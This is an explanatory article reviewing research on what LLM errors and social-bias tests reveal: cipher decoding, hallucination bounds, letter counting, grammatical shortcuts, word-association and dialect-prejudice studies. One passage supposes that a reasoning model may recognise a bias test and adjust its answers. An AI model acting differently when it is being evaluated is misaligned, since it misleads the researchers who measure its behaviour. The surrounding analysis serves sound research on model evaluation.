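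McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it stored a prior and multiplied by it, not that it actually does so. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured such a preference in three small models. They gave the models random strings of letters and asked which Caesar cipher shift had produced them. A random string contains no message, so it gives no evidence for one shift over another, yet every model preferred some shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Cheng and colleagues stress that the prior they recover summarises a model's behaviour and is not an object inside the model.

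### What different shifts reveal

Researchers can use the same cipher to separate causes of error, because they can independently vary the number of steps, the familiarity of the shift and the probability of the answer. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode seven-letter words at all 25 shifts, writing out each letter as they went. A model that only copied from its training data should do well at a shift of 13, by far the most common on the web, and badly at other shifts. If it applied the rule but sometimes slipped, it should do worse as the number of steps grew. If it were biased towards probable text, it should do better when the answer was "mariner" than when it was "xcbrouw".

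The models' accuracy at decoding shift ciphers generally fell as the shift grew, but jumped at 13. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was, even though it was writing out its steps. Accuracy rose again between shifts of 20 and 25, apparently because a model can undo a shift of 25 by moving one letter forward instead of 25 back. Copying would not easily produce that rise, so it is good evidence of learned structure, in this case a rule that the models applied, unreliably, to words that nobody had encoded before.

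GPT-4 scored almost perfectly when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers but otherwise kept the task the same. Its failures with letters are therefore weak evidence that it could not do the arithmetic, an example of the gap between competence and performance.

### Do reasoning models still lean towards probable answers?

Training a model to reason before it answers reduced the effect but did not at first remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the cipher test on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes a long hidden chain of reasoning. It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable ones. The researchers suggest that the effect may remain because the model also generates the hidden reasoning as text, with the same bias, or because it chooses between lines of reasoning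 partly by how plausible their answers look.

Those scores are now out of date, but there seems to be no published test of improbable answers on a reasoning model from 2026. The nearest figures come from *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested somewhat older models at all 25 shifts, but only on the most probable seven-letter words. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting, against 79.5% for GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers. *Rashid* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.1 failed to break ciphers without the key, but that task is far harder and normally requires a lot of coded text.

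Judging by o3-mini, a current model would decode nearly all the improbable words too. Any remaining bias might then appear in the amount of reasoning rather than in the score. This already happened with o1-preview on acronyms. It got 100% right when joining the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

Scores on this task also depend on the prompt. Under a different prompting method, o3-mini's score at the same setting fell from 98.4% to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to wrongly formatted answers. The lower score is therefore largely a measurement artefact, and does not show that the model could not decode ciphers.

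### Errors that follow from the training text alone

A better model can avoid the problem with ciphers, because the rule determines the answer. Other questions have one right answer that no rule determines. Knowing a person's name, for example, barely helps you work out their birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model (one that has had only pre-training) must get some of these questions wrong, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

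Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing statements with judging them. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They show that the model's rate of writing false statements is at least about twice this judge's error rate on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, apart from corrections that are usually small. If nobody could learn to tell the valid statements from the false ones, the judge will make many errors, so the model must write false statements.

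For birthdays, the important number is the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If it is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings were of species seen only once, we should expect about a fifth of future sightings to be of species not yet seen at all. In the same way, facts that appear once indicate how many the model has never met. For birthdays, the bound is

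error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is, and ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves at least 18% for a well-calibrated model.

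The bound does not make false answers inevitable in finished products. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never invent a birthday, though it would predict text very badly. Post-training can make a model admit ignorance somewhat more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher.

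The proof does not depend on how the model works inside, or even on its predicting one word at a time. The same bound would apply to a system that kept birthdays in a table. So if we find that a base model invents a fifth of all birthdays, we learn something about its training text but almost nothing about how it represents the birthdays it does know. The argument about ciphers has a similar consequence, because McCoy and colleagues used GPT-4's training objective to predict where it would fail, without looking inside it.

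Other errors do reveal something about a model's internals. Kalai and colleagues discuss trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". But it can use only "out of" to predict the next word, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. English text contains plenty of evidence about which pronoun to use, so the error shows that information about the subject never reaches the point where the model picks the word. For any recurring mistake, it is useful to ask whether the training text contained enough information to avoid it. If it did, the explanation must lie in the model or in the way people questioned it.

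### Counting letters that the model does not see

Training text contains ample information about spelling, yet models are known for miscounting letters. The usual explanation is that they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. "DEEPSEEK", for example, might reach a model as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered "two" or "three" each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

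Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this on newer models before an experiment about online shopping. They asked each of six models five counting questions, 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on. Overall accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with it, but the models differed greatly.

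| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Spelled out the word, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column explains much of the difference. With reasoning off, the Claude models usually spelled the word out in their answers, so they were still working step by step. The OpenAI models mostly replied in one short sentence, and they improved a lot with reasoning on. Six models are too few to prove the connection, but the results fit the idea that a model can count letters reliably only once they are separate tokens.

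The models clearly contain information about spelling. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, both got more than 99% right. Miscounting the letters in "raspberry" therefore shouldn't be read as a false belief about how the word is spelled.

Tokens are not the whole explanation. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 correctly counted three rs in "raspberry" 95 times out of 100, but never counted the three ws in the made-up word "waspbewwy" correctly. With reasoning on, it got both right every time. The answer is three in both cases, so a preference for common numbers cannot explain the difference. The first question closely resembles the well-known one about "strawberry", so GPT-5.4 may have learned the answer from the web, although the two words may also split into tokens differently. In an older test reported by Ku and colleagues, however,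 GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when there were 30 of them and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

### When grammar gives away the topic

Models can also respond to a question's grammar and neglect its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a sentence's sequence of parts of speech its template. They found that a model could answer "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template. If questions about countries usually have one template in training, a model can learn to treat that template as a sign that a question is about countries.

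Researchers trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. They gave each type of fact its own template, so that the grammar always matched the topic, and then changed the words and the templates separately. The largest model scored 94% on the original wording. It scored 93% when they replaced key words with synonyms, and also when they used antonyms, which should have changed the meaning completely. But when they put the same facts, in the original wording, into a template from another topic, its score fell to 40%. A model that had simply memorized that Paris goes with France should have given that answer in any template.

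The shortcut was weaker than the Paris example suggests. When Shaib and colleagues filled the right template with random words, the largest model scored only 13%. The template could lead a model to the answer despite a change of meaning in an otherwise fluent sentence, but it seldom did so when the sentence was nonsense.

The evidence that ordinary commercial models use such shortcuts is weaker. Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether texts were positive or negative. After they swapped in synonyms, it scored 69% with templates they classed as familiar and 36% with those they classed as unfamiliar. But they did not know what GPT-4o had trained on, so they classed a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that has just failed a question will often fail a close rewording of it, whatever the reason, so some of the drop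 comes from the method itself. They acknowledge that their GPT-4o results are speculative without its training data, and they did not test reasoning models. Their OLMo-2 experiment avoids this problem because they chose the templates themselves, but it shows what a model can learn from unusually uniform data, not how often this happens in practice.

### Are right answers any better as evidence?

A model that relies on a shortcut will get most questions right as long as the shortcut works. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haiku, so a question or two will expose the misunderstanding.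 A model might misunderstand in a way that no person would and still pass the exam. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. When they had to say whether something was an example, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 27% wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not.

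These results are good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. Definitions appear in many textbooks, so a model can reproduce one by copying its training text. It is less clear that the models misunderstood the concepts in a way that people don't. Rhyme depends on sound, which tokens obscure much as they obscure spelling, so some of the failures may be similar to errors in counting letters. Students also recite definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the same tasks.

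In another test, models judged examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%, so language models don't have to be as inconsistent as GPT-4o was.

Newer work also finds that models do better on familiar kinds of problems than on others. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 96% on standard probability exercises but 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which need only elementary mathematics. Models generally did better when they reasoned explicitly, but a model that writes out its reasoning can still reach a right answer through wrong steps. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports wrong steps in 16.6% of correct answers from models that did not write down the state of the problem as they went, and in up to 35% when the researchers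 disturbed the reasoning. The figure never exceeded 3% for models that recorded the state frequently.

Right answers can have several explanations, just as errors can, so they are not generally better evidence. If GPT-4 decodes an ordinary sentence with a shift of 13, it may have applied the rule, recognized words it had seen in code, or guessed a likely sentence from a few letters. If it decodes a word into "xcbrouw" at an uncommon shift, the other two explanations are very unlikely, because there are about eight billion seven-letter strings and neither text on the web nor a preference for probable text would lead a model to that one. GPT-4 got nonsense words wrong more often than right, but its successes on them are the best evidence in the experiment that it had learned the rule.

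## Association tests and surveys for social bias

Most social stereotypes can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers can't count a model's mistakes as they can with ciphers. Many instead measure whether a model links one group to a set of ideas more closely than it links another. The approach comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people link the ideas. People who report egalitarian views often still show a bias on versions about race or gender.

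### Stereotypes in word vectors

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced reaction time with the distance between word vectors. A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers (here 300) that represents one word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers used GloVe, an existing set of vectors computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

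The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Take a target word w, such as "rose", and two lists of attribute words, A (pleasant words) and B (unpleasant ones). The association of w is

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B.

The Word Embedding Association Test compares two lists of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects):

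effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each list contains one word. "Rose" has a cosine of 0.5 with "love" and 0.2 with "filth", so its association is 0.3. "Wasp" has cosines of 0.1 and 0.3, so its association is −0.2. The difference between the associations is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.25, which gives an effect size of 2. That is the highest possible value, but any two words with different scores would reach it, even scores of 0.01 and 0. The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, so it means little until each list has enough words to vary. If we add "tulip" with an association of 0.1 to the first list and "moth" with 0 to the second, the effect size falls to about 1.7.

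Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychology experiments, so they could not pick words to suit the result. They reproduced every human association they tested. Flowers were associated with pleasantness more than insects were (effect size 1.50), and European American names more than African American names (1.41). Men's names were associated more with careers, and women's names more with family (1.81). They warn against comparing these effect sizes with those from human tests, because the "subjects" here are words rather than people.

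The vectors also contained accurate information about society. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the occupation name's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. Caliskan and colleagues conclude that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". This is hard to dispute as a claim about text, since the vectors had no other source. But the correlation also means that the test can't distinguish a prejudice about who should be a nurse from a fact about who is one.

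The score is also a difference between differences, so a positive result does not show whether the flower vectors are near pleasant words or the insect vectors are near unpleasant ones. Neutral words would help settle this, but *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that many such studies include none and that their word lists are usually short. The test of careers and family, for example, used only eight names for each sex.

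### The programmer and the homemaker

The most famous example of bias in word vectors came from a different kind of test. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the software returns "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did the same arithmetic with vectors made from Google News articles. Starting from "computer programmer", they got "homemaker". They also found that "father" was to "doctor" as "mother" was to "nurse".

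Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the usual analogy programs never return a word that appears in the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to", they cannot return "doctor", so even unbiased vectors would yield some other word. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the standard method returned "doctor". It also returned "computer programmer" when given "man is to computer programmer as woman is to".

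Analogies are a poor test of bias whether or not the search is allowed to return an input word. Without a ban on input words, the search usually returns one of them. It reports, for example, that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. It would therefore miss a stereotype that was present, so its results don't show that the vectors are unbiased.

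With the ban in place, small choices changed the answer. When the query used "he" and "she", the answer for "doctor" was "nurse", but with "man" and "woman" it was "gynecologist", which is still a kind of doctor. Bolukbasi and colleagues' own formula gave "midwife", but only because they had kept just the 50,000 most frequent words in the vocabulary, which excluded "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th.

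Analogy tests are also less reliable when researchers can choose which answer to report from a list of candidates. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias that accidentally ran a query backwards. It had in effect found that "caucasian" is to "criminal" as "black" is to "police", but reported the reverse as evidence of prejudice against black people. Later versions corrected this, and the last one reported that "christian" is to "familial" as "muslim" is to "warzone". When Nissim and colleagues reran that query, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average among the candidates.

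Nissim and colleagues still accept that word vectors encode human biases, citing Caliskan and colleagues. Their correction doesn't affect the association test, which compares words chosen in advance and never searches for an answer, so it has no possible answers to ban. The correction also doesn't affect a less famous result from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end.

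These associations are a modest example of learned structure, because they come from the wider contexts in which words appear and not simply from common phrases. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex when it is unexpected. Counting these phrases alone would link "nurse" with "male", yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female".

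### Asking a chatbot to sort words

GloVe and similar software give each word one fixed vector, but a modern language model computes new activations for a word in every sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) adapted the test to these models by putting the same words into short sentences, such as one about who likes what, and comparing output probabilities. But companies often keep the internals of their best models private, so outsiders need a test that uses only a model's answers.

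Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, designed one, the LLM Word Association Test. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. Half of the words might concern home and half the office. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about the office) − 1.

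The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one run with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score for that run is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

GPT-4 had looked almost free of bias on earlier tests. When a question gave too little information to tell who had done something wrong or failed at something, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Yet when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of the stereotypes. Larger models tended to score higher for bias.

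### A hidden association or an invitation to stereotype

Bai and colleagues compare the models to people who sincerely endorse equality but still react in biased ways. On this account, pre-training builds biased associations, and post-training teaches the model not to state them but doesn't remove them.

But the task itself might also prompt the stereotyped answer. The instructions don't allow the answer "neither", so the model has almost no way to divide "wedding" and "salary" between Julia and Ben other than at random or by the stereotype. Someone who took the prompt for a puzzle might sort the words the same way without believing that women belong at home. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) argues that the test is indirect rather than implicit, because it hides its purpose but does nothing to make the answer automatic.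 The study gave people a version of the test to check whether they were deliberately reasoning about categories.

One way to reduce the pressure of a forced choice is to ask about one person at a time. When Bai and colleagues did this with decisions instead of word lists, GPT-4 became less biased. For example, it almost always agreed that female students should study science. But it was still noticeably less likely to assign an unfavourable role to someone from a group that does not usually face discrimination. So the forced choice accounts for some of the bias but not all. Psychologists would add that comparisons are better at revealing weak preferences.

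The words used in a test can also make its results misleading. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. It measured how often the model linked "black" rather than "white" with negative words, guilt or weapons, where 50% would mean no preference. Post-training raised the figure from 64.1% to 91.4%, even though it cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model chose the Black name for the negative words only 38.5% of the time. When they made it clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, the figure for "black" was 93.6%, nearly the same as with no explanation.

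Sun and colleagues infer that the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours, so the words don't trigger the caution it learned about race. They still regard the result as racial bias. They may be right, but English also uses "black" negatively in phrases such as "black mood" and "blacklist", so a model could associate the colour with misery without associating Black people with it. Names are better evidence for this model, and the results with names point slightly in the opposite direction. Bai and colleagues also found the strongest racial bias with the word "black" and less with African and Arab names. However, ambiguity about colour can't explain the results for Julia and Ben.

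### What happens when the model reasons first

If a model answers by reflex, then giving it time to reason might change the answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with 50 runs for each stereotype and model, both with and without reasoning. The average scores were:

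| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most convincing, because the researchers used one model and changed only its reasoning setting. OpenAI's two scores come from different models, which may differ in many ways besides reasoning. Llama had no reasoning mode, so the researchers told it to think step by step. Gemini had one, but its small drop in bias was not statistically significant. Reasoning therefore does not reliably reduce bias in every model, and newer models may behave differently.

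Apsel and Jones then ran the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" tends to appear near bad things, such as damage, and "restore" near good ones, such as health, although people rate both words as neutral. The models also rated such words as neutral but, taken together, still matched them with good and bad words in the expected way. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model, so it does not seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values that a model learned in post-training, which cover race and gender but not the verb "cause". Their results for individual stereotypes fit this explanation fairly well. Reasoning had the most effect on the link between race and guilt, and almost none on words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin", which have ordinary uses that don't involve people.

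These results count somewhat against the idea that the models are just playing a sorting game. If they were, more reasoning should help them find the expected pattern more reliably, but the scores of Claude and OpenAI's models fell. But a model that reasons may also recognize a bias test and adjust its answers. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings when its user asked whether it could be wrong, though Bai and colleagues had found that GPT-4 mostly failed to notice bias in its answers. Reading the models' written reasoning would help to decide between the two explanations, but Apsel and Jones leave that to later work.

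A hidden association and an invited stereotype are compatible explanations for a high score. A model cannot sort words by a stereotype it has never learned, so a high score is good evidence that the model has the information. But a sociologist who studies sexism could also sort the words perfectly, so we still need to know whether the model uses the stereotype when nobody has invited it to.

### Survey questions and the letter A

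Some researchers give models opinion polls and compare the answers with those of real populations to try to find out whose views a model has absorbed. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner examined this method by giving 43 models multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the options strongly influenced the answers. For example, models tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this preference, the answers were close to uniformly random, whatever the model's size or training text.

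This measurement artefact can look just like a social bias. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time on a question with two options, regardless of what they say. It seems to hold a strong opinion when the options are in one order, but its answers split 50–50 when averaged over both orders. If 52% of older people and 80% of younger people say yes to the question, a researcher who compares the averages will find that the model represents older people better, even though random answers would represent them equally well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where models appeared to match whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may depend less on the order of the options, but shuffling the options takes so little effort that researchers have little excuse for leaving it out.

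Bai and colleagues shuffled the order of both the names and the words in their test, so a model's tendency to choose the first name would push its average score towards zero rather than look like a stereotype.

Julien Boelaert and colleagues, in *Machine Bias* (2025), asked whether models can stand in for human respondents in opinion research. They found that on each topic the models' answers varied much less than people's and were often far from them, but the direction of the error changed from topic to topic with no evident pattern. They call this machine bias, to distinguish it from the social bias that critics had warned of, in which models would favour the views of particular social groups.

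If a model had absorbed the outlook of, say, young urban graduates, its errors should lean their way on religion, immigration and family life alike. Errors that lean toward one group on religion and another on immigration don't support the idea that the model represents any group's outlook. Such machine bias is still a fault, and a serious one for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with software. But a researcher who looked at only one topic could easily mistake it for inherited social bias.

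### Do association scores predict what a model does?

An association matters more if it affects decisions, so Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of two people and then divide two tasks between them. For example, a model might profile Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decide which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models made biased assignments on 19 of the 21 topics, though the biases were weaker than in the word test. They refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-test prompts.

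Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt to find out whether one bias predicts the other. Each one-unit increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If a score of zero meant even odds, the highest possible score of 1 would mean a 73% chance of a discriminatory decision.

That is a sizeable effect, but the design probably inflates it. GPT-4 made each decision with its own word pairings already in its context. A model that has just written "management – Ben" may give Ben the management workshop just to be consistent, and the correlation would then reveal little about any lasting association. Researchers could avoid this by giving the two tasks in separate conversations and comparing the results across many stereotypes or models. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decision task mirrors the word test, which limits how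 far the result applies to ordinary use.

Bias scores from word vectors predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than its own answers did. Bai and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's vectors, so they used vectors from two separate OpenAI products. Scores from these vectors correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. Earlier studies that Bai and colleagues cite had found little correlation between bias in a model's vectors and bias in how it performs tasks. Psychologists similarly dispute whether the original human test predicts how people behave.

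In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2024) argues that finding a prompt that brings out a stereotype should surprise no one, because post-training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of input and can't cover every possible prompt. Removing every association would also remove harmless or useful ones, such as the knowledge that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women. She suggests asking how likely a test's prompts are to come up in practice. Few people will ask a chatbot to write "Julia" or "Ben" after a list of nouns, but plenty of employers might ask one to summarize and rank résumés.

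## Changing only a name or a dialect

When an employer gives a chatbot résumés to assess, the name and dialect in each one can hint at the applicant's race or sex without stating it. To test whether a model responds to such hints, researchers give it matched pairs of texts that differ only in the name or the dialect. The design is older than language models. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that job applicants with White-associated names got about 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-associated names. Researchers have since run similar tests on models, including tests of hiring decisions and mortgage applications.

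A matched pair doesn't prompt a model for a stereotype the way an association test does. If a model's answers change, on average, when only the name changes, then the name caused the change. But researchers usually want to know whether the group that the name suggests caused it. The name could also affect the answers because it is rare, because the model reads it in several pieces, or because it belongs to a celebrity. Further tests are needed to separate these explanations.

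### The same tweet in two dialects

Linguists have long played people recordings in two languages or dialects and asked what the speakers are like, a method called the matched guise technique. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it to written text, using prompts that don't mention race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar, along with translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "I be" to "I am".

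The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability of 37 adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is

score(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x | African American English version) / P(x | standard version)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version of a tweet and 0.1% after the other version. The natural log of their ratio is about 0.69. If another pair gives the same numbers reversed, it contributes −0.69 and the average is zero. A positive score means the model links the adjective more with African American English. How common "lazy" is in general doesn't affect the score, because it cancels out of the ratio.

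Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting a tweet, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers call the stereotypes linked to the dialect covert and those linked to the named group overt.

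In GPT-3.5, the adjectives that Americans applied to Black people in a 1933 study scored 0.187 higher on average than the other adjectives, so the dialect made them about a fifth more probable relative to the rest. Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' covert stereotypes as more negative than any recorded in experiments with people. That comparison is shaky because the human studies asked people openly about a named group. It would be fairer to compare the models with people judging the same tweets.

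### Jobs, verdicts and the effect of human feedback

The same method can be used with jobs instead of adjectives. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and Standard American English with psychologist, professor and economist. Across the models, the link with dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. For GPT-3.5, it accounted for 2%, which was not statistically significant. The analysis excluded GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release enough of its probabilities.

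In another experiment, the prompt described someone accused of an unspecified crime whose only statement was a tweet. The models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in Standard American English. For GPT-4, the figures were 49.8% and 35.3%. When the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% of the African American English tweets and 22.8% of the Standard American English tweets.

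These totals mix the translated pairs with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which differ in topic as well as grammar. In the translated pairs alone, the gap in convictions is larger (8.5 percentage points instead of 6.6) and the gap in death sentences is smaller (3.0 instead of 4.9). The tweets have no bearing on guilt, so the difference in the translated pairs has to come from the wording. The verdict was whichever word had the higher probability after an adjustment for how common it was. When the two probabilities are close, a very small shift can change the verdict, so these gaps don't measure how strongly the models lean.

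Developers post-train models on people's ratings of answers, partly to remove prejudice. To see whether this works, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05. Covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between the two more than doubled.

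Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. Gaps in post-training would explain the results equally well. Post-training can't cover every kind of prompt, and the people who rate answers may never see a case in which only the dialect differs. OpenAI may also have changed more than the feedback between the two models. Under either explanation, a developer who checked only the overt answers would have thought the problem largely solved.

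### Dialect, or just unusual text?

The translations change more than grammar. They correct informal spellings such as "cus", and one turns a racial slur into "guy". Another translates "finna", which means "about to", as "finally". The models might therefore be responding to slang, informal spelling or a slightly different meaning.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the three oldest models, with short phrases that differ in one feature. "She be drinking" was more strongly associated with the 1933 stereotypes than "she's usually drinking", and each of the seven other features they tried had the same effect on average. "He am going", which is wrong in every dialect they were studying, had no effect. Random typing errors and word changes produced about half the effect of the real dialect (0.048 compared with 0.097), although that text was much harder for the models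 to predict. Some of those random changes imitate the dialect by accident, for example by deleting "is". Appalachian English produced about half the effect of African American English on a set of translated stories, and Indian English produced no reliable effect.

Unfamiliar text therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in these models. The results for short phrases are also hard to explain as copying from the training corpus, because the researchers generated the phrases from lists of verbs and the effect appeared across them. The models seem to have learned to associate particular features of grammar with a set of ideas about the speaker. The same tests might not give the same results on a model from 2026.

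### Judging two tweets side by side

Recruiters compare applicants with one another, and so do models that rank them. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test whether comparison changes the bias. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated each tweet alone in one condition and saw both versions together in the other. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

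When DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets separately, the absolute value of Cohen's d was above 0.5 for 8 of the 12 traits. When it rated them side by side, the value was above 0.5 for 11, and the average d was about 52% larger. The average size of the differences also grew, so d did not increase only because the differences became more uniform. Rating side by side also widened the gaps on most traits in the other two models, but not consistently in some further versions of Llama.

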